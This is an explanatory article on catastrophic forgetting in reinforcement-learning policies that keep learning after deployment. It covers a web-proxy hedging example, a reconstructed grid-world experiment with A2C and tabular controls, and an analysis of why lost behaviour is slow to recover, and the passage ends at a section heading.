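# Catastrophic forgetting in deployed reinforcement-learning policies when input conditions change and return

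## Learning policies, changing inputs and what counts as forgetting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used it to run cooling plants, manage inventories and steer balloons through the stratosphere. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for the most part, these systems stop learning before they enter service. A program that keeps learning in service can adapt to new conditions, but in doing so it can lose behaviour that suited older ones and then perform badly when those conditions return. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

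For example, requests to a busy website pass through a proxy, a program that hands each request to one of several servers. Servers sometimes stall, so the proxy can "hedge": if no answer has come after a timeout, it sends a duplicate request to another server and takes whichever answer arrives first. At night, when the servers are nearly idle, an early duplicate barely slows other requests. At midday, duplicates lengthen queues that are already long, so it may be better to wait longer before hedging, or not to hedge at all. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) simulated such a proxy in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, using traffic records from a production web cluster. Real traffic doesn't divide neatly into day and night, but this simplification is enough to show the problem.

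### From rewards to a policy

At each decision time the agent (the learning program) observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, after which the environment moves to a new state. In the simulated proxy, the state includes the queue lengths, recent processing times and the rate of incoming requests. Every half second, the agent chooses either one of six timeouts between 3 and 300 milliseconds or no hedging. The reward is the negative of the 95th-percentile response time in that half second, so faster responses earn a higher reward.

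One reward is a poor guide to an action, because a duplicate sent now may clog the queues a few seconds later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the discount factor $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two decisions a second, that is about 50 seconds. At midnight, the next morning's rewards have effectively no weight in such an objective, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to preserve its daytime behaviour overnight.

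The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights. Policy-gradient methods change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. In the version that matters most here, each experience contributes an update of this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R_t - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

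The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The bracket compares the return that followed with $V(s_t)$, the return expected from that state, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of hedging, and that it starts at zero, so the agent hedges with probability 0.5. The agent hedges and gets a return of −30, when the expected return was −40. The bracketed term is +10, the gradient term is 0.5, and with $\alpha = 0.02$ the parameter rises to 0.1. This raises the probability of hedging to about 0.525. Training adds up many such updates, and if the same parameter also governs midday behaviour, updates made at night change that behaviour too.

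The expected return $V(s_t)$ comes from a second learned function, the critic, which is trained to reduce the squared gap between its predictions and the returns that follow. The policy is called the actor. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the return alone gives a gradient that is correct on average but very noisy, and that subtracting a prediction that depends only on the state removes much of the noise without changing the average. The average does not change because the action probabilities always sum to one: $\sum_a \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta = 0$. The difference $R_t - V(s_t)$ estimates the advantage of the action, so the method is called advantage actor-critic. Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of the agent that updated one network at different times. In the A2C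 variant, the copies update together.

### Why some methods discard their data

The update above is correct on average only if the current policy chose the action. Experience from last week's policy over-represents the actions that policy chose most often, and without some correction it moves the weights in the wrong direction. On-policy methods such as A2C therefore collect a batch, take a training step and discard the batch. Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) conclude that such methods are inherently prone to forgetting. By dawn the agent at the proxy has trained for hours on night traffic and has no stored daytime examples to balance it.

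Off-policy methods can keep old data because they learn something different. Q-learning, the standard example, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed. This target depends on what the action led to, and it makes no difference which policy chose the action or why. An agent can therefore store its experience in a replay buffer and train on random draws from it. The price, by Mnih and colleagues' account, is more memory and computation for each interaction. Hamadanian and colleagues add less stable training and greater sensitivity to settings.

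The ability to reuse old data also doesn't guarantee that the data are still stored. Abbas and colleagues had an agent play ten Atari games in rotation, for 20 million frames each, so each game returned only after 180 million frames of the others. A typical buffer in such experiments holds one million frames.

Running many copies of the agent in parallel does not replace a buffer in this respect, although Mnih and colleagues introduced it as an alternative to one. Their copies explored different parts of a game at the same time, which gave each update varied experience. But a hundred proxies in one region all receive night-time traffic at the same time, so running them in parallel adds no daytime data to those updates.

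### The outside input

What separates day from night at the proxy is something the agent cannot affect. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, give the formal model. Alongside the state there is a context $z_t$, and three relations define the process:

$$a_t \sim \pi(s_t, z_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, z_t, a_t).$$

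The context affects both the reward and the transition rule $T$, but states and actions don't affect the context. Queue length is part of the state because hedging changes it, while the rate at which people click on links is part of the context. Wind acting on a robot and the bandwidth available to a video player are also context. The assumption that the agent doesn't affect the context can fail, for example when slow pages drive visitors away and so change the agent's own traffic. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people abandon health apps when the prompts are delivered badly.

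Outside inputs also make learning noisier. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), an A2C agent sends jobs to one of two servers, and the best rule is to pick the shorter queue. Standard A2C had trouble learning this rule. When a burst of large jobs followed a good choice, the return was poor, and the critic, whose input included only the queues, attributed the poor return to the choice. Mao and colleagues then gave the critic the actual sequence of arrivals after each decision, which is available in training once the episode is over. This reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%. It did not bias the gradient, because the arrivals do not depend on the actions.

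A regime is a period, or a range of contexts, in which the same behaviour is best. The context may jump, drift or cycle, and the production traffic that Hamadanian and colleagues plotted in 2022 did all three, sometimes with no pattern they could discern. Regimes are not part of the model itself. "Day" and "night" are labels that an engineer puts on a continuous quantity, and a poorly chosen boundary can itself cause harm.

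Mao and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the context, and the next context depends only on the current one, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ as its state. In such a process, the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. With discounted returns, it has an optimal policy that never needs to change. A single fixed policy could therefore handle both day and night, so an agent that has to relearn the day every morning suffers from a fault in its training. If the context is hidden, the problem is only partially observable, and that conclusion no longer follows.

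### Four failures that look alike

The proxy's response times jump at eight in the morning, when daytime traffic returns. An operator who watches only response times cannot tell which of several different problems caused the jump.

A frozen policy, whose parameters do not change in service, can perform badly when traffic is unlike anything in its training. Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) trained policies with A2C on one day-long traffic record and tested them on others, in a simulator that matched the "live" system perfectly. Performance fell whenever the two records differed, even when they were fairly similar. This is a failure to generalise rather than forgetting, because the policy is unchanged and will do as well as ever when familiar traffic returns. Freezing is a reasonable choice where the task does not change. Gazi and colleagues cite the example of an agent that was trained in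 simulation, deployed as a fixed controller, and beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo.

The policy may instead have kept learning overnight and overwritten what it had learned about the day. This is catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense, and the idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits its discovery to two papers, one by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and one by Ratcliff soon after. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five training trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a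 conflicting one also forget, but gradually, which is why the networks' forgetting was called "catastrophic". Both papers attribute it to the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalise.

French's review includes an experiment with rats that is closer to the proxy. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had lost the original learning. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. French offers complete loss only as one reasonable interpretation of the result. Still, the design (one condition, then another, then the first again) is the one that exposes forgetting in a deployed policy.

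A third possibility is that the network has lost its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Abbas and colleagues compare their Atari agent with a hypothetical agent that starts from scratch at every switch. The hypothetical agent forgets everything but returns to the same level of performance each time, and the Atari agent ended up below that level. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that a network may also keep its old abilities while failing to learn new ones.

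The remaining possibility is that the agent cannot tell day from night. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare this to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. They call a set of contexts non-overlapping when every policy that has no memory and cannot observe the context must do appreciably badly in at least one of them. In a simple example with two actions, the correct action earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, and which action is correct switches when the regime changes. A policy that picks the left action with probability $p$ averages $2p-1$ in one regime and $1-2p$ in the other. These averages sum to zero, so no value of $p$ is good in both regimes. Even an agent that forgets nothing therefore has to change its behaviour at every switch, and it loses reward each time.

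Memory of recent events helps an agent work out where it is when its current view is not enough. Protecting old weights does not solve this problem. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a grid world where an agent gathers mushrooms, sees only its near surroundings and may face rewards that change without notice. Several methods designed to keep networks trainable did not make up for the limited view. Agents with simple traces of past observations, or with recurrent networks (which carry information forward from step to step), kept up with the changes but still performed worse than search-based baselines.

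If a saved copy of yesterday's midday policy does well this morning and the current policy does not, the policy changed overnight, which rules out a frozen policy. This comparison does not distinguish overwriting from a hidden regime, since the copy would do well in both cases. To distinguish them, one can train a single policy on mixed day and night data, with exactly the inputs that the live policy receives. If the mixed-data policy does well in both regimes, the inputs were sufficient and the order of training caused the live policy's poor performance.

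Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test at the proxy, giving one A2C policy features that identified the workload. When each workload lasted as long as a policy needs to learn it from scratch, the single policy did much worse than a set of separate policies, one per workload. The single policy matched the separate ones when the workloads alternated a thousand times faster, which in effect mixed the training data.

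## Demonstrating the loss in a three-by-three grid

Forgetting is hard to isolate in a working proxy because the traffic, the queues and the policy all change at once. In a grid of nine cells, an experimenter can read every probability in the policy. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, by Hamadanian and colleagues, uses such a grid to show A2C losing a behaviour and slowly relearning it. The formal model of context above comes from the same paper. An early version circulated in February 2023 as *Locally Constrained Policy Optimization for Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Input-Driven Environments*, which uses "input" for what the later text calls context. The current version, dated 3 March 2025, appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and the project page lists it as a spotlight paper.

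### Building the grid

The agent moves one cell at a time from a starting cell to an exit. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step onto the exit, which gives 0. The episode stops after 20 steps if the agent has not reached the exit. The context is the mode of the centre cell, which is either ordinary or a trap, and entering the trap gives a reward of −10. The agent observes its position and the mode. The best possible return is −3 when the centre is ordinary and −5 when it is a trap.

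Those two returns rule out a completely open grid. The eight outer cells form a ring, and no two cells on a ring of eight are more than four moves apart. With the last move free, an agent could always get round the centre at a cost of 3 or less, so the detour could never cost 5. Something has to lengthen the way round. A single wall between A and B is enough in the layout below, which is a reconstruction from the returns and not a copy of the original drawing:

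```
A | B   C
D   E   F
G   H   I
```

The agent starts at A and leaves at C. When the centre, E, is safe, the route A–D–E–F–C takes four moves and returns −3. Leaving the centre through B is just as short. When E is a trap, the best route is A–D–G–H–I–F–C, which takes six moves and returns −5. Because of the wall, the agent can only go from A to D. D is the only cell that requires a different move in the two modes: the agent should go right if the centre is safe and down if it is a trap.

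Anyone rebuilding the experiment must also decide whether the episode continues after the agent enters the trap. Ending it there would give an untrained agent an easy way to avoid a larger penalty, since wandering for 20 steps returns −20 and the trap gives only −10. If the episode continues, the agent receives the −10 and still has to find the way out. The short route through an active trap then returns −12: −1 for the first move, −10 for the trap, −1 for the next move and 0 for the last. The calculations below assume that the episode continues.

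Forgetting also depends on the form of the network's input. Nine inputs can mark the cell and a tenth the mode, all feeding a small hidden layer whose weights are used in both modes. If each of the 18 combinations of cell and mode instead had its own input, connected directly to the action probabilities, no two combinations would share a weight. Training in one mode then could not overwrite anything learned in the other.

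Training proceeds in epochs, each a round of collecting experience and updating the network. How many epochs each event takes depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the network, so a rebuild should produce the same events in the same order, but not at the same epochs. Switching modes once behaviour has settled is therefore safer than copying the published switching times. Policy-gradient training also varies a good deal between random seeds, so a single run is weak evidence.

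### The run, from epoch 0 to epoch 20,000

In the run that Hamadanian and colleagues report, the centre was safe for the first 4,000 epochs. The trap was then active until epoch 16,000, and the agent learned to go round it. When the centre became safe again, the agent could see the change because the mode was one of its inputs, and it had learned the right response during the first 4,000 epochs. But it behaved poorly until about epoch 18,000. An agent trained with the paper's constrained method recovered almost instantly.

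The agent took about 2,000 epochs to recover, half the length of the first safe phase. The first learning may have finished well before epoch 4,000, so these figures don't show that the agent relearned twice as fast. The fair comparison is with a fresh agent that starts training in the safe grid. If the old agent needs as long as the fresh one, its earlier training has saved it no time. French's review reported this result for the rats that relearned the 40-second interval.

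Under the grid's rules, an agent that still walks around the centre when it is now safe scores −5 instead of a possible −3, so it loses 2 points per episode. If an epoch held 100 episodes, the agent would lose 400,000 points over 2,000 epochs. These losses are calculated from the rules, not measured. An agent partway through relearning may score worse than −5, and one that wanders until the time limit scores −20.

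An agent with a perfect detour habit gets −5 while the trap is active and −5 after it has gone. Its return does not change at epoch 16,000, so an alarm triggered by a fall in return would not go off. Only someone who remembers that the agent used to get −3 in this mode would notice the loss. The opposite habit is much easier to notice. An agent that keeps taking the short route after the trap becomes active gets −12 when −5 is possible, a loss of 7 per episode.

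### Reading the policy at the decisive cell

Returns come only from the active mode, so between epochs 4,000 and 16,000 they don't show how the agent would behave if the centre were safe. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore also tracked the policy's action probabilities in both modes throughout the run, at the cell where the agent has to choose between the short route and the detour. This probe tests the policy on the inactive mode without training on the result.

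In the reconstructed grid, the probe takes two evaluations of the network per epoch. The experimenter feeds it cell D with the mode input set to "safe", reads the four action probabilities, then does the same with the mode set to "trap". The agent doesn't have to take a step. Hamadanian and colleagues measured the change in these probabilities by total variation distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the actions is

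$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no action in common. A natural reference for a rebuild is the policy that always takes the best action, which makes the distance one minus the probability that the agent takes that action. If the agent at D turns right with probability 0.9 when the centre is safe, the distance is 0.1. If training with the trap lowers that probability to 0.2, the distance rises to 0.8.

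This distance also converts into expected return. If the agent makes no mistakes elsewhere and takes the detour whenever it does not turn right at D, its expected return in the safe grid is $-3 - 2d$, so a distance of 0.8 gives an expected return of −4.6. The conversion fails if the agent also makes mistakes in other cells, which a probe of one cell cannot detect. Running whole episodes in the inactive mode, with learning switched off, would test those cells too and would take little effort in a simulator.

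In the published run, the probe showed the loss as soon as training with the trap began to change the safe-mode behaviour, but the returns didn't show it until the centre became safe again, 12,000 epochs after the trap appeared. For most of the run, the agent's returns looked good even though it would have failed if the mode had switched back.

The probe also showed that during the last 4,000 epochs, with the centre safe again, A2C forgot how to behave when the trap is active. This loss never affected the returns because the run ended before the trap came back. The returns had recovered by about epoch 18,000, but A2C had regained one behaviour while losing the other, so the next switch would have started another recovery period.

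### The same algorithm with a table

The run does not show whether the task itself makes forgetting unavoidable. To check, Hamadanian and colleagues kept the algorithm but replaced the neural network with a table. The tabular agent did not forget. Its table had 18 rows, one for each combination of the nine cells and two modes, and each row had its own entries.

The policy-gradient update explains why. Let $\theta_{s,z,b}$ be the table's preference for action $b$ in cell $s$ and mode $z$, and let the action probabilities in each row be proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,z,b}}$. When the agent takes action $a$ in cell $s$ and mode $z$, the gradient term for any entry in the table is

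$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s,z)}{\partial \theta_{s',z',b}} =
\begin{cases}
\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(b \mid s,z) & \text{if } (s',z') = (s,z),\\
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $b$ is the action taken and 0 if not. While the trap is active, every experience has $z = \text{trap}$. The nine rows for the safe mode therefore receive updates of exactly zero for 12,000 epochs. When the centre becomes safe again, the agent resumes with the probabilities it had at epoch 4,000.

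The wrong optimiser settings can spoil this control when someone rebuilds it. Many optimisers use momentum, which keeps changing a row for a while after its gradient has dropped to zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters a little at each step, would pull the unused rows towards equal probabilities over thousands of epochs. Either could make a table appear to forget for reasons unrelated to shared weights. Plain gradient steps avoid both problems.

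The tabular control received the same information as the network, so the inputs were sufficient. It also discarded its data after each update, as A2C always does, so discarding data is not enough to cause forgetting by itself. It causes forgetting in combination with a network in which an update for one mode can change behaviour in the other.

Hamadanian and colleagues support the experiment with a proof for tabular Q-learning. It shows that the estimates converge to the correct values if the contexts keep recurring and change only between episodes. In the grid, Q-learning must keep trying every action in every row, and a mode that never returned would leave half the rows unfinished. If the mode stays fixed within an episode, the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ always uses rows of the same mode, so each mode is a separate problem with its own nine rows. The proof does not carry over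 directly to A2C, which learns only from the actions its current policy chooses and may almost stop trying some of them.

A table is a good diagnostic in this grid, but it would be a poor remedy at the proxy. With ten measurements at ten levels each, the table would need ten billion rows, and the agent would learn nothing about neighbouring rows from its experience in one.

### Two further controls

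The grid is an easy case. It is one tiny environment with two modes, which switch cleanly and then stay fixed for thousands of epochs, and the agent always observes which mode it is in. That A2C forgets even here is good evidence that forgetting does not require a complicated task or a hidden context. But the 2,000-epoch recovery time is specific to this grid and network, so it can't be used to estimate recovery for a proxy whose traffic drifts between regimes without clear boundaries. Two simple changes to the grid would bring it closer to such cases and would also separate explanations that the original run can't distinguish.

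One is to hide the mode, so that the agent sees only its position, and keep everything else the same. Its returns should follow much the same course as those of the forgetful network. It should learn the short route, walk into the trap after the first switch, learn the detour, and keep taking the detour after the centre becomes safe. The cause is different, though, because at D the agent has one set of probabilities for both modes, as in the earlier two-action example. The two probe distances, measured from the best action in each mode, therefore add up to at least 1 whatever the training, whereas both can be zero when the mode is visible.

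A tabular agent helps to tell these cases apart. When the mode is hidden, its table has nine rows instead of 18, and training with the trap overwrites the entries that the safe mode uses, so this agent should also have to relearn after every switch. If a network with the mode visible takes as long to recover as one with the mode hidden, it is getting little benefit from the mode input. If it recovers faster, the difference measures how much of the old mode-specific behaviour survived.

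Hiding the mode also changes what counts as the best policy. Suppose that the agent turns right at D with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the detour, and that the trap is active for a fraction $q$ of the time. Its average return is

$$(1-q)(-5+2p) + q(-5-7p) = -5 + p(2-9q).$$

If the trap is active more than two-ninths of the time, the agent does best by never entering the centre, which gives it −5 in both modes. If the trap is active less often, the best choice without memory is to walk through the centre every time and accept the occasional −12. So when the mode is hidden, an agent that always takes the detour may have found the best compromise rather than forgotten anything.

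The other control applies the mixed-data test to the grid by keeping the mode visible but switching it rapidly. The amount of training in each mode should match the original run. By epoch 16,000, when the centre became safe again, the network in that run had trained for 4,000 epochs with a safe centre and 12,000 with a trap. Making the centre safe in every fourth epoch gives the same totals, with the two modes mixed throughout. The experimenter then compares the probe at epoch 16,000 in the two runs.

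If the mixed run does well in both modes, that would again suggest that the order of the data is the problem. It would also show that the network can hold both behaviours, which the tabular control cannot show because it replaces the network. If the mixed run also does badly, the order is not the main problem. The hidden layer may be too small, the learning rate may be wrong, or a bug may keep the mode from reaching the network. Gradually lengthening the stretches, from one epoch to thousands, would then show how long this network can train on one mode before it starts to lose the other.

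## Why the behaviour is lost and why it returns slowly

How long a policy can train in one regime before it loses another depends on how much the two regimes share. For a policy with two actions and three weights, a few lines of algebra give the size of the loss and the time to recover. They also show that a policy that has become confident in the wrong action can take longer to learn the correct one than an untrained policy.

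### Two regimes and three weights

Suppose that the proxy has only two choices, to hedge or to wait. Hedging is correct at night (regime A) and waiting is correct at midday (regime B). The correct action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The policy receives three numbers as input:

$$x_A = (k, 1, 0), \qquad x_B = (k, 0, 1).$$

The first number is the same in both regimes, and the other two identify the regime. The policy multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the logit $z = \theta \cdot x$, the log-odds of hedging. The probability of hedging is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A larger $k$ means the policy relies more on the weight that both regimes use.

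In regime A the expected reward is $p$, and its gradient is $p(1-p)\,x_A$. Exact gradient ascent, which averages over both actions instead of sampling one, therefore moves the weights along $x_A$. A step of size $s$ in that direction changes A's own logit by $s(k^2+1)$ and B's by $sk^2$. The fraction that carries over is

$$\rho = \frac{k^2}{k^2+1}.$$

Let the policy start with all weights at zero and train in A until A's logit reaches 4, where it hedges with probability 0.98. B's logit has then risen to $4\rho$, although hedging is wrong in B. Training in B until its logit reaches −4 means moving it by $4 + 4\rho$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that movement carries back to A. A's logit ends at

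$$4 - \rho(4 + 4\rho) = 4(1 - \rho - \rho^2).$$

With $k=0$, the regimes share nothing and A keeps its logit of 4, as the table did in the grid experiment. With $k=1$, $\rho$ is 0.5 and A's logit falls to 1, so the policy still hedges at night with probability 0.73. With $k=2$, $\rho$ is 0.8 and A's logit falls to −1.76, which lowers the probability of hedging to 0.15. The policy prefers the wrong action once $\rho$ exceeds 0.618, which happens at $k$ of about 1.27. As $k$ grows, the two inputs become indistinguishable in practice and A's logit approaches −4, as when the regime is hidden.

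The same $\rho$ that does harm when the regimes conflict would help if hedging were correct in both, because training in A would give B a head start of $4\rho$. In a network with hidden layers, $\rho$ is not constant. For a small step, the overlap between the gradients of the logit in A and the logit in B replaces it, and an engineer can calculate that overlap at any point in training.

Much of the forgetting happens after the policy has learned B well enough. With $k=2$, by the time the policy waits with probability 0.9 at midday, its probability of hedging at night has dropped to 0.42. More than half of the training time in B remains, and this further training raises the midday probability to 0.98 and lowers the night probability to 0.15.

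### How long recovery takes

When A returns, its logit has to climb. The size of the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and close to zero when the policy is nearly certain, whether or not it is correct. This flattening is called saturation. If the unit of time absorbs the step size, the reward gap and the length of the input, the logit obeys

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{2 + 2\cosh z}.$$

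Integrating $2 + 2\cosh z$ gives the time needed to move from $z_0$ to $z_1$:

$$t = 2(z_1 - z_0) + 2\sinh z_1 - 2\sinh z_0.$$

The table gives the time to reach a probability of 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2.

| Starting logit | Starting probability of the correct action | Time to reach 0.9 | Compared with an untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ($k=1$ above) | 0.73 | 9 | 0.7 times |
| 0 (untrained) | 0.50 | 13 | 1 |
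| −1.76 ($k=2$ above) | 0.15 | 22 | 1.7 times |
| −4 | 0.018 | 76 | 5.7 times |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 429 | 32 times |

With a step size of 0.02 and $k=2$, one unit of time is ten gradient steps, so the 22 units are about 220 steps. Reducing the reward gap from 1 to 0.1 would multiply all the times by ten. The unit also depends on $k$, so each row should be compared with an untrained policy that has the same inputs.

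With $k=1$, the policy has lost much of its night-time skill but still relearns it faster than a new policy would learn it. With $k=2$, it takes longer than a new policy despite its earlier training in A, because it first has to undo what it learned in B.

From a deeply wrong start of −4, the policy spends 49 of the 76 time units with less than a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, then improves quickly. An operator who watched only the first half would see an agent that seemed unable to learn. Compared with an untrained policy, starting at −4 increases the lost reward by a larger factor than the recovery time. The total expected shortfall, the sum of $1-p$ until the policy reaches 0.9, is about 61 for a start at −4 and 3 for an untrained policy, a ratio of 20.

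A longer stay in B makes the return to A slower. After a long time $T$ in B, B's logit is roughly $-\ln T$, and A's logit has fallen by $\rho \ln T$ plus a constant. Recovery time grows exponentially with how negative A's logit is, so it grows roughly as $T^\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$, doubling the time in B eventually multiplies the recovery time by about 1.7. Even a modest overlap does not protect A permanently. With $k=1$, A's logit reaches zero when B's reaches −6, and it keeps falling if training continues.

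### More than two actions

The formula agrees with theory on softmax policies, which turn one logit per action into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that exact gradient ascent on a table of logits always converges to the best policy. Its shortfall in reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. When $c$ is 0.01, this bound is ten thousand times larger than when $c$ is 1.

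A companion paper from the same year, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, gives the bound in the other direction. It shows that from some starting policies, escape takes at least $C/(\Delta \cdot \pi(a^*))$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the best and second-best actions, $\pi(a^*)$ is the starting probability of the best action, and $C$ is a constant. The two-action formula has the same form, since for a very negative $z_0$ the term $-2\sinh z_0$ is close to $e^{-z_0}$, which is close to $1/p$.

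With three or more actions, the best action can fall further behind another action before it catches up. In one example from the convergence paper, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The gradient for each logit is the action's probability times its advantage, so the second-best action's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. The policy moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. The simulated proxy has seven choices, and neighbouring timeouts may perform almost equally well, so when a regime returns, the policy could easily move towards a second-best timeout first.

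*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how such a trap sustains itself. Suppose a policy nearly always picks a mediocre action and occasionally tries a terrible one. The terrible results pull the average down, so the mediocre action looks good by comparison and its probability rises. Mei and Osband multiply each gradient term by a factor that shrinks for actions that are both rare and worse than average. They prove that this removes the trap for tables of logits.

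The proof doesn't extend to shared weights, and the counterexample resembles a conflict between two regimes. One parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states. The action gives a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other. The best policy never takes the action, and ordinary policy gradient learns this. The modified method settles at a probability of about 0.116 because it underweights the rare −100 reward, and its average reward is −5.2 per episode.

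The wait can be far longer in tasks with many states. Li et al., in *Softmax policy gradient methods can take exponential time to converge*, constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of steps needed to converge grows at least exponentially with the effective horizon. Their policy starts with equal probabilities and uses exact gradients, so neither a bad starting policy nor noise causes the delay. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they give little indication of how often a deployed policy would encounter such a problem.

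### Noise, entropy bonuses and a stale critic

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled actions, but in the three-weight policy each sampled update is still a multiple of the current regime's input. So if plain gradient steps take B's logit to −4, A's logit still ends at $4(1-\rho-\rho^2)$, whatever path the updates take. Sampling noise affects how long the policy takes to reach that point, and sometimes whether it reaches it.

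At a logit of −4 the policy selects the correct action about once in 56 decisions, and at −6 about once in 404. With an accurate critic, a correct choice raises the logit in proportion to $(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one raises it in proportion to $p^2$. Correct choices therefore account for 98% of the expected increase in the logit at −4, although they make up fewer than 2% of decisions. A batch of 50 decisions at that logit has a 40% chance of containing no correct action, so identical policies can recover at quite different times.

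*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) finds that sampled updates have the same plateaus as the exact gradient. It treats problems with a single state and gives a convergence rate whose constant can be very large after a bad start. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses a continuous-time approximation and adds a condition on the learning rate. With two actions, the policy always moves towards the better one on average, and a learning rate slightly below the reward gap is small enough. With more actions, the learning rate may have to be as small as the square of the gap. Otherwise the policy can settle at random on one of two similar actions while it is still eliminating the bad ones.

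An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying uncertain. With a bonus of strength $\tau$ and a reward gap of 1, the two-action equation becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(1 - \tau z).$$

The bonus keeps the logit between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.25$, B's logit stops at −4 however long B lasts, so the 429-unit recovery cannot occur. The bonus also doubles the speed of recovery at −4, and the time to reach 0.9, computed by numerical integration, falls from 76 units to 58. However, an untrained policy needs 21 units instead of 13, and even a fully trained one picks the wrong action nearly 2% of the time. Mei and colleagues prove more generally in their convergence paper that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a policy that is slightly off the best one. The bonus does not reduce $\rho$. Raising it only after a switch would avoid the permanent drawbacks, but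 the agent would first have to detect the switch.

The critic causes a different problem, because after a switch it still predicts the returns of the previous regime. Subtracting a wrong prediction leaves the average gradient unchanged but alters the individual updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a prediction that is too low makes a policy commit to whatever actions it happens to take, since every result is better than predicted, while one that is too high makes the policy less likely to repeat its recent actions.

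At the proxy, the direction of the critic's error depends on the time of day. All responses get faster at night, so a critic trained at midday underestimates returns. Most updates then reinforce the policy's midday behaviour of waiting, and correcting it depends on rare, large updates from the few times the policy hedges. In the morning the critic overestimates returns, so small, frequent updates push the policy away from its night-time behaviour.

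Chung and colleagues fixed the value prediction at −1, which was too low for a test with two actions that paid 1 and 0. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse action. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales the updates and makes them very large for rare actions. Ordinary policy gradient is safer, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that an accurate value prediction can make the natural version converge to the best policy too. The risk is therefore greatest just after a switch, before the critic has caught up. In actor-critic methods that replace the later part of the return with the critic's prediction, a stale critic also shifts the average gradient.

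### Forgetting without an outside switch

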